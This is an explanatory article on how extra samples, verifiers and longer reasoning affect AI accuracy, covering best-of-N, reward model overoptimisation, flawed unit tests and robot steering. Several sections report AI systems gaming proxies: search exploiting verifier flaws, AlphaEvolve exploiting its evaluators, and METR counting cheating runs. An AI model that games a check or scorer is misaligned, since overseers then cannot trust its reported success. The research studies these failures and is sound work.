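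For a few individual questions, the researchers collected 1,000 marked answers each, estimated the ROC curve and used it to predict accuracy at different budgets. The predictions were close to the simulated results. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to three samples and then diverged, much like the three invented verifiers. Because the researchers used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the curve and to simulate the results, the agreement is better evidence that the formulas are correct than that they can forecast accuracy on new answers.

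They also ran both methods on the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers and two larger Qwen3 models verifying them. Rejection sampling stopped after 25 attempts, and a question counted as wrong if no answer had passed. As predicted, rejection sampling did better than best-of-N at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, the two verifiers did equally well with little compute, but their results diverged as compute grew. The proofs cover only single questions, so these averages are separate evidence that the pattern holds across a mix of questions.

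### A contest between the best right answer and the best wrong one

Yano and colleagues describe best-of-N as a contest between correct and wrong samples. If each sample is correct with probability p, about Np of the N samples are correct and N(1 − p) are wrong. The system returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct sample outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. The result depends on typical scores when N is small and on the upper tails of the two score distributions when N is large, because the tails determine how fast each group's highest score grows.

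This gives four patterns. The first step, from one sample to two, improves accuracy if a random correct answer beats a random wrong one more than half the time. The eventual result depends on whose tail reaches further. The last column gives the conditions when both sets of scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve:

| At first | Eventually | Correct answers' scores, compared with wrong ones |
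|---|---|---|
| Rises | Approaches 100% | Higher average, wider spread |
| Falls | Approaches 100% | Lower average, wider spread |
| Rises | Approaches 0% | Higher average, narrower spread |
| Falls | Approaches 0% | Lower average, narrower spread |

The third pattern is the dangerous one because the verifier looks good in tests with small budgets. It can arise if the verifier recognises most correct answers and scores most wrong ones very low, but scores a few wrong ones very high.

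If the scores of correct and wrong answers have equal spreads, the group with the higher average wins in the long run. The limits of 0% and 100% agree with the ROC result. For Gaussian scores with unequal spreads, the ratio of correct to wrong answers at very high scores either shrinks towards zero or grows without bound, so there is no intermediate ceiling like verifier A's.

The highest of N Gaussian scores is roughly the average plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations. In the third pattern, setting this equal for both sides gives a turnover point of

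N = exp((difference of averages)² / (2 × (difference of standard deviations)²))

Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.3. The means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, so the turnover comes at about 259 samples.

This is only an approximate crossover between the two highest scores, not the best number of samples. The formula ignores p, although a low p gives wrong answers many more chances to get the highest score. In the paper's tests with artificial Gaussian scores, the turnover point was close to the best budget, but the two can be far apart. In the example with p = 0.5, direct calculation puts the best budget at between 10 and 20 samples, with an accuracy of about 71%. By 259 samples, accuracy has fallen to about 65%. Right and wrong answers get the highest score equally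 often only at roughly 4,000 samples, because √(2 ln N) overestimates the highest scores.

The turnover is also extremely sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. Changing that difference from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the turnover to 7 samples, and changing it to 0.2 moves the turnover to about 270,000.

Yano and colleagues checked whether real scores meet the conditions for the third pattern. They used six reward models to score the samples Brown and colleagues had collected, which contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score and wrong answers had a wider spread.

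The predicted turnover point varies enormously. On GSM8K questions answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one small reward model scored correct answers 4.2 on average and wrong ones 1.1, with variances of 1.9 and 5.3 respectively. With these figures, the formula gives a turnover at about 280 samples. For the same reward model on harder mathematics problems answered by a weaker model, the two variances were nearly equal, and the formula gives a turnover at far more samples than anyone could draw.

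These figures pool many questions, but the theory describes one question at a time. Real scores are also not exactly Gaussian, and the fit matters most for the highest scores, where there is little data. For four of the reward models, average accuracy over all problems was still rising at 8,192 samples, although accuracy on some problems had fallen steeply. The conditions for an eventual decline can therefore be common even if average accuracy doesn't fall at any budget used in practice. Yano and colleagues also turn their formula into a rule for when to stop sampling.

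### When quality is a matter of degree

The quality of an essay or a business plan is a matter of degree. Suppose each candidate has a true value V, and the verifier's score is V plus an error X. Picking the highest score favours candidates with high true value, but also candidates with large positive errors. This does not imply that strong enough selection always leads to overoptimisation.

If value and error are independent, Gaussian and zero on average, then a candidate with score t has an expected true value of

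t × (variance of V) / (variance of V + variance of X)

When the true value and the verifier's error have equal variances, a high score is on average half true value and half error. More samples raise the highest score, so they also raise the expected true value of the chosen candidate, even though the verifier overestimates it by a growing amount. If the error has four times the variance of the true value, the improvement is slower but doesn't reverse.

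Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explain why the shape of the error distribution matters so much. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) Gaussian tails fall off quickly. Among draws at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are also at least five above. A candidate with a high total of value plus error is therefore much more likely to combine a fairly high value with a fairly large error than to have an extreme amount of either.

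A heavy-tailed distribution, by contrast, falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, as the distribution of financial returns appears to do. A much larger error is then not much less likely than a large one. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, nearly all the very high totals combine an enormous error with an average true value.

A simple example has much the same effect. Suppose value and error are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, but one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault in the verifier and gets a score of 100, whatever its quality. The table gives the expected true value of the winner, in standard deviations above the average candidate:

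| Candidates | Gaussian error only | With the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The flaw in the verifier hardly matters with ten candidates, but with 10,000 it almost certainly determines which one the system chooses, and that candidate is no better than the first one it generated.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. The paper is mainly about training models against a learned reward, but two of its theorems concern rejection sampling, which keeps only candidates that score above a threshold. Both theorems assume that true value and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to its average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail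 is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

Heavy tails in the true value have the opposite effect. If a few candidates are extraordinarily good and the verifier's error has a lighter tail, very high scores come mostly from true value.

One reader of the 2023 post objected that "catastrophic" is the wrong word for a result no worse than making no selection. Kwa replied that the name was modelled on "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a model losing a skill entirely. He added that independent error cannot push the expected value below the average. Selection can do harm only if high errors tend to occur with low value.

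### When the error depends on the answer

The scores of real reward models seem to have light tails so far. Kwa and colleagues had two open reward models score tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly Gaussian, although one set of scores for random text was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring inputs also found no extreme scores. But the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, so they could not rule out rare, very large errors.

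If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, stronger selection should not make results worse. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that stronger selection with learned reward models did make results worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, though the errors in those reward models may also have had heavier tails.

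Their counterexample shows how easily the good case fails. The true value is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier's error is independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. The expected true value then rises without limit as the threshold rises. But if the verifier improves so that it makes no error on candidates whose true value is below −1 or above 1, and stays the same for the mediocre ones in between, the expected true value stops rising.

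This happens because the verifier now scores excellent candidates at exactly their true value, while it can still overrate mediocre ones. To score at least 5, a candidate needs either a true value of at least 5, which happens about three times in ten million, or a mediocre value and a large error, which is more than 10,000 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected true value as 0. It should be 1, because the better mediocre candidates need smaller errors to pass, but this doesn't change their conclusion that reducing the verifier's errors on the best answers can make selection much less useful.

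The same dependence also explains Yano and colleagues' third pattern. Their scores are Gaussian and so have no heavy tails, but accuracy still falls towards zero because the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of correct ones. If the spreads were equal, the error would be independent of correctness and accuracy would not decline.

Another reader of the 2023 post doubted that independent error is a good model of the cases people worry about. A proxy usually works well in the situations that led people to choose it and badly elsewhere. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dolls than humans. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written with superhuman skill at manipulation. In such cases, searching for higher scores leads towards candidates whose scores no longer measure quality.

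## What happened when answers were selected by real proxies?

Whether extra samples eventually make results worse depends on the quality of the few candidates that a verifier scores highest, which nobody knows in advance. Researchers have therefore tested this by letting a system select answers with an easily computed proxy, then grading those answers by a stricter standard that takes more resources to apply. Results got worse in several of these experiments, but in others the average was still higher at the largest budget than with a single sample.

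### Unit tests that miss bugs

Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested rejection sampling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks that each come with a few unit tests. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked whether the programs were correct with extended versions, to which other researchers had already added many more tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

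One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program by the model CodeGen also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones. Another task was to sort a list of number words, such as "three one three", in ascending order. Code Llama 7B wrote a program that passed the original tests but dropped repeated words. Other false positives gave correct results but were too slow for large inputs.

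False positives, the wrong programs that passed the original tests, also tended to be worse code in other respects. When Stroebl and colleagues asked for a particular naming style, short lines or a comment on every line, false positives broke these instructions more often than correct programs did, for every model they tested.

None of these errors would have shown up if the researchers had used the original tests both to select programs and to grade them.

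### Why a weaker model cannot catch up

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command models.

The formula for the accuracy of an accepted answer predicts this pattern. If two models face the same tests, the one that writes fewer correct programs will have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and so write more wrong programs that the tests fail to catch.

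Their simplified description of Llama 3.1 8B shows how low the ceiling can be. It treats 58% of the HumanEval tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one.

With these figures, the model solves 56% of the tasks with a single attempt and 72% with unlimited attempts. A stronger model that solves more than 72% on its first attempt stays ahead however much compute the weaker one uses. In the actual data, many of the weaker models would not reach GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

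Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. In 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks that the researchers kept, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. On these tasks, the gap between weak and strong models was even wider. Some of the counted errors are debatable because a few tasks don't specify what a program should do in unusual cases, such as an empty input list.

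### How the cost of errors limits the number of attempts

The best number of attempts falls quickly once errors have a cost. The same description of Llama 3.1 8B gives these results when compute is free:

| Harm of a wrong program, as a multiple of the benefit of a correct one | Best number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 |

The first rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and the second raises it to 97%. On a hard task, each attempt has a 13% chance of producing a correct program and a 22% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If a wrong program that passes does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should give up after two attempts. If it does eight times as much harm, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

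Stroebl and colleagues also measured the best number of attempts directly. They shuffled each model's 200 programs per task 1,000 times and calculated the average benefit of stopping after each number of attempts. When the penalty for an error was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison.

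When errors carried a smaller penalty, the number of useful attempts differed considerably between models. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with later attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so the limit on useful attempts was much higher for the latter. The researchers found no intuitive reason for this difference. GPT-4o gained little from extra attempts, whatever the penalty for errors.

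These numbers may not carry over to current programming systems. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones solve far more of these short tasks on the first try. People wrote the original tests, but in practice a system often has to write its own, and those may also reject correct programs. The researchers excluded tasks whose original tests did this. They also studied only attempts made from scratch. A modern coding agent can read the error message from a failed test and repair its program, and this experiment did not measure how well that works.

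Imperfect tests still limit the accuracy newer models can reach by resampling, though that limit may be very close to 100% for a strong model with good tests.

### A learned verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems and trained verifiers for them. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and each verifier learned to predict which solutions reached the right final answer.

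For new problems, the system returned the solution with the highest predicted chance of being right. With a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then started to fall in tests that went as high as 3,200. The researchers suggest that a long enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly, and that this risk eventually outweighs the benefit of more candidates.

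Selection still helped a lot at moderate amounts of compute. With 100 solutions per problem, the 6-billion-parameter system did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 solutions in most of their experiments because that achieved most of the gain with modest compute.

They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This suggests that the verifiers often relied on rough signs of a good solution rather than checking the argument thoroughly. Such signs can separate typical right answers from typical wrong ones but fail on the rare wrong answer that shows all of them.

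### Measuring the rise and fall

Human judgment is the standard for essays and advice, but collecting enough of it to trace a whole curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It compared pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They used the smaller models as proxies and treated the gold model's score as the true quality of an answer.

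As the number of samples grew, the gold score of the selected answer first rose and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the distance between two probability distributions, that of the answers the model usually writes and that of the answers the system selects. The distance d is the square root of a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

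d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

The gold score then closely followed

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants for each proxy. The α term describes the benefit of selection, while β describes a loss that grows with the square of the distance. Here are the results for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. Scores are in standard deviations above the average unselected answer:

| Samples | Distance d | Gold score |
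|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is about 150 samples in this example. It falls back to zero at d = α/β, which would take about 24 million samples. The decline is slow because d grows slowly with N. Even at 60,000 samples, a user with this proxy would do much better than with one sample, though not as well as by stopping at 100.

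Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. Dorner and colleagues' proof that results at small budgets cannot predict results at large ones still holds, because it covers every possible verifier. The reward models in this experiment were all of one type and learned from the same source, so their errors may follow a more regular pattern than those of verifiers in general.

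The loss term β shrank steadily as the proxy got larger. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A stronger generator therefore didn't make the proxy safer to use with more samples, at least for the two sizes tested.

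Independent Gaussian errors could not explain the decline, so the researchers think it comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps a reader.

The experiment uses the scores of another reward model, the gold model, as the truth. The gold model is a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so they may share some errors, and the experiment can't detect an answer that both overrate. It also doesn't measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. The true decline could therefore be steeper than the measured one. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, and the constants would need to be measured again for any current system.

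### Guided search on easy and hard questions

Best-of-N selects once from finished answers, whereas beam search selects repeatedly while the answers are still being written. Suppose the budget is 16 and the system keeps a quarter of its candidates each time. The model writes 16 possible first steps, and a verifier scores them. The system keeps the best four and has the model write four continuations of each, which makes 16 again. It repeats this until the solutions are complete, then selects a final answer.

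*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes Gao and colleagues' best-of-N experiments as the special case of beam search with only one round of selection. It traces the underlying problem to 1993 work by Thrun and Schwartz on programs that learn from rewards. When a program picks the highest of several noisy estimates, that estimate is on average too high. A program that selects at every step can make this error many times in one solution.

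Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 competition mathematics problems. They generated solutions with Google's PaLM 2 and gave each method a budget of up to 256 solutions. Their proxy was a process reward model, which estimates after each step how likely the solution is to end in the right answer. Their version of best-of-N combined the scores of solutions that had the same final answer. They checked the selected answers against the correct ones.

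Beam search did much better than best-of-N with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind. Snell and colleagues then sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the generator solved each one in 2,048 attempts, and compared budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. The results differed sharply between levels:

| Difficulty | Beam search with a larger budget |
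|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (easiest) | Accuracy fell, while best-of-N showed no such decline |
| Levels 3 and 4 | Consistently better than best-of-N |
| Level 5 (hardest) | Little progress with either method |

Search did harm on the easy questions, even though the verifier judged those most accurately. Most samples on an easy question are already right, so search has little to gain. Snell and colleagues argue that further selection then mainly amplifies irrelevant features that the verifier scores highly. Search sometimes produced solutions that ended in repetitive, nearly empty steps, and sometimes solutions with only one or two steps. On harder questions the generator rarely finds the right path by itself, so even an unreliable verifier is useful.

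Stroebl and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the most false positives on hard tasks. But they counted the harm from wrong programs, while Snell and colleagues counted only correct answers. A method can raise accuracy on hard questions from 10% to 20% and still give users mostly wrong answers.

The researchers also tried lookahead search, in which the model writes up to three further steps before the verifier scores the current one, much as a chess program searches deeper before using its evaluation function. With the same total compute, it generally did worse than the other methods. The extra steps use compute that could have gone to more candidates, and the researchers also suspect that the stronger search exploits the verifier more. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

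Their first verifier failed even sooner. They trained it on a public collection of human judgments about GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-N easily exploited it. They suspect this was because PaLM 2's solutions were too different from GPT-4's. For the final experiments, they trained a verifier on PaLM 2's own solutions. To label a step, they had the model continue from it several times and counted how often the continuations reached the right answer. A verifier that works well with one generator may therefore need retraining to work with another.

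### Choosing a robot's movements

In robot control, a bad choice can cause physical harm. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues studied a model that moves a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. They ran all the experiments in simulation.

The model proposes N short movements. A verifier predicts the effects of each over the next five control steps, scores it for safety and progress, and picks the one with the highest combined score. The robot carries out that movement, and the process repeats. A run lasts at most 200 control steps, so it can include up to 40 selections.

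The researchers compared a perfect verifier, which predicts with an exact copy of the simulated world, with three verifiers to which they had deliberately added errors. One misjudged the positions of objects, typically by about ten centimetres in each direction. The other two assumed that the arm responds too weakly or too strongly to commands. The measure of truth was whether the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule, such as touching a person's hand. There were 60 test cases, with ten runs each:

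| Verifier | Candidates per movement | Safe completion | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Assumes the arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Assumes the arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Misjudges positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |

The three imperfect verifiers reached an average safe completion rate of 47.0%, so more candidates still improved the average result, by about half as much as with a perfect verifier. The evidence for this improvement is not strong, because a rate based on 600 runs has a standard error of about two percentage points. When positions were misjudged, the gain was only four runs out of 600.

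The perfect verifier predicted the next five control steps without error, but it did not predict whether the whole run would succeed. This may be why safe completion reached about 50% with five candidates and hardly improved after that.

Results declined in some groups of tasks as the number of candidates grew. In the hardest tasks near people, with the verifier that assumed too strong a response, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18% of runs. When Khattar and colleagues increased the number of runs per case from 10 to 18, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%, while it stayed above 80% with the perfect verifier. In the task of handing over a soda can, safe completion fell from five runs in ten with 5 candidates to one in ten with 75.

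The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, and they note that the groups overlap. With 60 cases and several verifiers, some curves would decline by chance. Some declines were also not clear cases of reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises while true quality does not. In the tasks near people, the proxy score of the selected movements also fell between 30 and 75 candidates.

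A frying-pan task is a clearer case. When positions were misjudged, the average proxy score of the selected movements rose from 0.12 to 0.20 as the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, while their average true score fell from slightly above zero to slightly below it. The robot almost never completed the task, although it reached 100% success with the perfect verifier.

The researchers also ran a more systematic analysis on saved decisions from 40 of the cases. Among the movements that the verifier predicted to be safe, they looked at the one with the best progress score. When positions were misjudged, this movement broke a safety rule in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. In separate runs with the other two verifiers, the number of unsafe choices that the verifier missed rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. A larger set of candidates contains more movements that are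 dangerous but look safe and efficient.

Total violations still fell slightly on average. A larger set is also more likely to contain a movement that is actually safe, so the robot may have had to accept known violations less often.

These errors were all artificial, and a real robot's verifier might make milder or worse ones. Khattar and colleagues cite a study by Bakshi and Bose in which planning with rewards learned from human preferences cut the true result by up to 76%. In that study, best-of-N could do worse than taking a single proposed action.

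### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The mathematics experiments above counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. This is enough for someone who only needs the number, but a student or an engineer may need a valid argument, for which the final answer is itself only a proxy. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions labelled correct for training their verifier reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

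Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step. The checkers ignored small slips but marked a solution as a false positive if its answer was right and it had a serious flaw, such as a missing calculation, a misused theorem or an unfounded assumption. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer to a contest problem without any calculation. Llama and Qwen models generated the solutions, and learned reward models selected among them, with budgets of up to 256 samples.

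Both measures of accuracy generally rose with more samples, for best-of-N and for two kinds of tree search. But accuracy by the stricter measure stayed lower at every budget, and extra samples did not close the gap. More compute therefore produced more valid solutions, but a right answer did not become a more reliable sign that the solution was valid.

Among solutions that reached the right answer, a larger share were flawed on harder problems. The share was also higher for general models than for models trained for mathematics. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a smaller share of flawed solutions than the general Llama model with 70 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

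This problem affected coverage most. Judged by final answers alone, coverage was far higher than best-of-N accuracy, which suggests that the model often finds a solution that the reward model fails to select. The gap was much smaller when people checked the reasoning, so many of the supposedly missed solutions probably reached the right answer through luck or bad reasoning.

Lucky guesses can add a lot to coverage. Answers in the AIME, one of the contests in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model using a wrong method still has many chances to hit the right number, though it doesn't guess evenly among the possible answers.

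Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two open models to find the flawed solutions, and all three did poorly. These models and the generators were older, and none of the generators used the long chains of thought that are now common. Checking by hand also limited the study to 100 problems from each of two collections and 90 from the AIME. The exact size of the gap today is therefore unknown.

### Agents that search for a better score

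An AI agent that does machine-learning research can spend hours improving its own proxy score. It typically trains a model, tests it on a validation set (examples set aside for comparing versions), makes a change and tests again. It then submits the version with the best validation score, which the researchers grade on a separate test set.

Even without cheating, an agent that searches this way tends to overestimate its success. Suppose it tries 100 versions that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on 1,000 validation examples. If the chance errors are independent, the best validation score will be about 83%, but the submitted version will still get only about 80% on the test set. In this case, the only harm is the inflated estimate. If the versions differ in quality, the agent may also choose a worse one because it happens to fit the validation examples.

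Toledo and colleagues (2025) found such losses in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. Their agents searched for high validation scores, but the versions they selected did worse on the test set than others they had already found. The final choice therefore lost some of the benefit of a longer search.

In evolutionary code search, the proxy is a program, and a flaw in it can be easier to find than a solution. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the versions that an automatic evaluator scores highest. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) describes its use on a large collection of mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve made real progress on some of them, but it also exploited weaknesses in its evaluators.

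An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the task is to place points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart, and the evaluator accepts distances between 0.99 and 1.01 to allow for rounding. The search can then split the points evenly between two tiny clusters one unit apart. Every pair with one point in each cluster passes, so the arrangement gets an enormous score without solving the problem. Exact arithmetic would close this loophole and bring the evaluator much closer to a perfect verifier.

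Cheating of this kind can also distort measurements of what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends greatly on whether cheating runs count as successes.

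## Does working longer help when a model must judge its own answers?

When a language model reasons for longer in a single run, it relies on its own judgement instead of a separate verifier that compares finished candidates. It writes an idea, evaluates it, revises or drops it if needed, and stops when it judges the answer good enough. The user sees only that final answer. When asked for the median program, the model may find that its first version fails on lists of even length and fix it, but it may also replace a correct program with a wrong one.

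In a long run, a model can build on its earlier work, such as a lemma it has proved or a bug it has located, whereas each separate sample starts from scratch. But a later step in a long run can also damage that earlier work, while a new sample leaves the previous ones unchanged.

### Repairs and new mistakes

Suppose that each extra round of checking turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability c, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability s. If the answer is right with probability a before the round, then afterwards

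new a = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Suppose each round has a probability c = 0.2 of correcting a wrong answer and s = 0.05 of making a right answer wrong. An answer that starts with a 60% chance of being right reaches 65% after one round and about 69% after two, and approaches 80% with further rounds. An answer that starts at 90% drops to 87.5% after one round and also approaches 80%. The limit is c/(c + s), wherever the answer starts. More rounds therefore raise accuracy on questions where the model starts below this limit and lower it where the model starts above.

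If s is zero, the model never gives up a right answer, so accuracy cannot fall. Real rates differ between questions and probably change during a run. For a mistake the model cannot recognise, such as a misreading of the question, c may be close to zero, in which case more rounds will not fix it.

### How training shapes the model's judgement

Developers improve these rates with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of steps in successful attempts more likely.

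Suppose a model solves an equation correctly in 60 of 100 attempts. If it also substitutes its answer back into the equation, it corrects 15 of the 40 wrong answers but changes 3 of the 60 right ones to wrong ones, which leaves 72 right. Attempts that include the check get more reward on average, so training makes the check more common without anyone having to grade it. But this reward exists only for tasks with checkable answers, and the skill may not carry over to giving advice, where the model has no equation to test its answer against.

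The skill may also not extend beyond the lengths the model practised. Tillman distinguishes gains within the compute used per task in training from gains beyond it. To prevent one enormous training task from setting the limit, he defines it as the level N at which only 1% of all training compute went to tasks that used more than N each. He then proposes two measurements. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If that trend predicts a rise from 50% to 56% when compute doubles from N, and the model reaches 53%, the slope is 0.5.

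Tillman expects that working longer can improve results further in fields where incremental progress is easy to recognise, such as mathematics and computer security. A model that can tell whether a revision is an improvement can keep its good revisions and discard the rest, even in a run far longer than any in training.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The broadest test on recent models comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They added earlier results from two computer-security tests, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

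In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each submission, it received a prompt to refine the answer or try something substantially different. Without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, the feedback was the number of points scored. Each model made five runs per task with feedback and five without. When a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the model's own summary replaced the earlier part.

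The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the largest one tested, with both conditions combined. The last column shows that gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 advanced mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
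| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 difficult health conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | under 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were large but varied greatly between models. On FrontierMath, 11.7 points is only about one and a half problems. The gain on Terminal-Bench was small partly because evaluators already allow so many tokens there that the largest budget was less than 1.5 times the usual one. Scores rose more per doubling of the budget on Terminal-Bench than on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving at the largest budget.

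HealthBench is the clearest case of a flat curve, with scores barely changing as the token budget grew more than 600-fold. But McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when three submissions in a row gave the same answer, and every HealthBench run without feedback ended that way. The models stopped producing new answers long before they used up their tokens, so the result is little evidence of what ten million tokens of productive work on a health question could achieve.

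The study also tests repeated attempts and tool use better than it tests very long chains of thought, because each call to a model allowed at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers chose that limit because Humanity's Last Exam had reported that accuracy peaks there.

In the security tests, the model could usually check its progress. On 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and find hidden text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, and three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after little progress and Claude Mythos Preview after completing most of the attack.

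This ordering fits Tillman's expectation that long runs are productive when progress is recognisable. But outsiders don't know how much compute was used per task in training, so they can't tell whether any of these gains came from using more than that.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Ten runs solved 61% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 42% for one run. On FrontierMath the difference was less than three percentage points, and three of the newer models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did worse with ten runs than with one.

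An attempt at a hard mathematics problem has no chance without a certain amount of uninterrupted work, so splitting the budget among too many attempts wastes it. A question that tests expert knowledge may need only a different starting idea. But coverage counts the ten runs as a success if any one of them is correct, and a user would still have to find the right answer among them.

### What being told the result is worth

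Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. The next table shows how many points repeated submission added between a run's first answer and its best one.

| Benchmark | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
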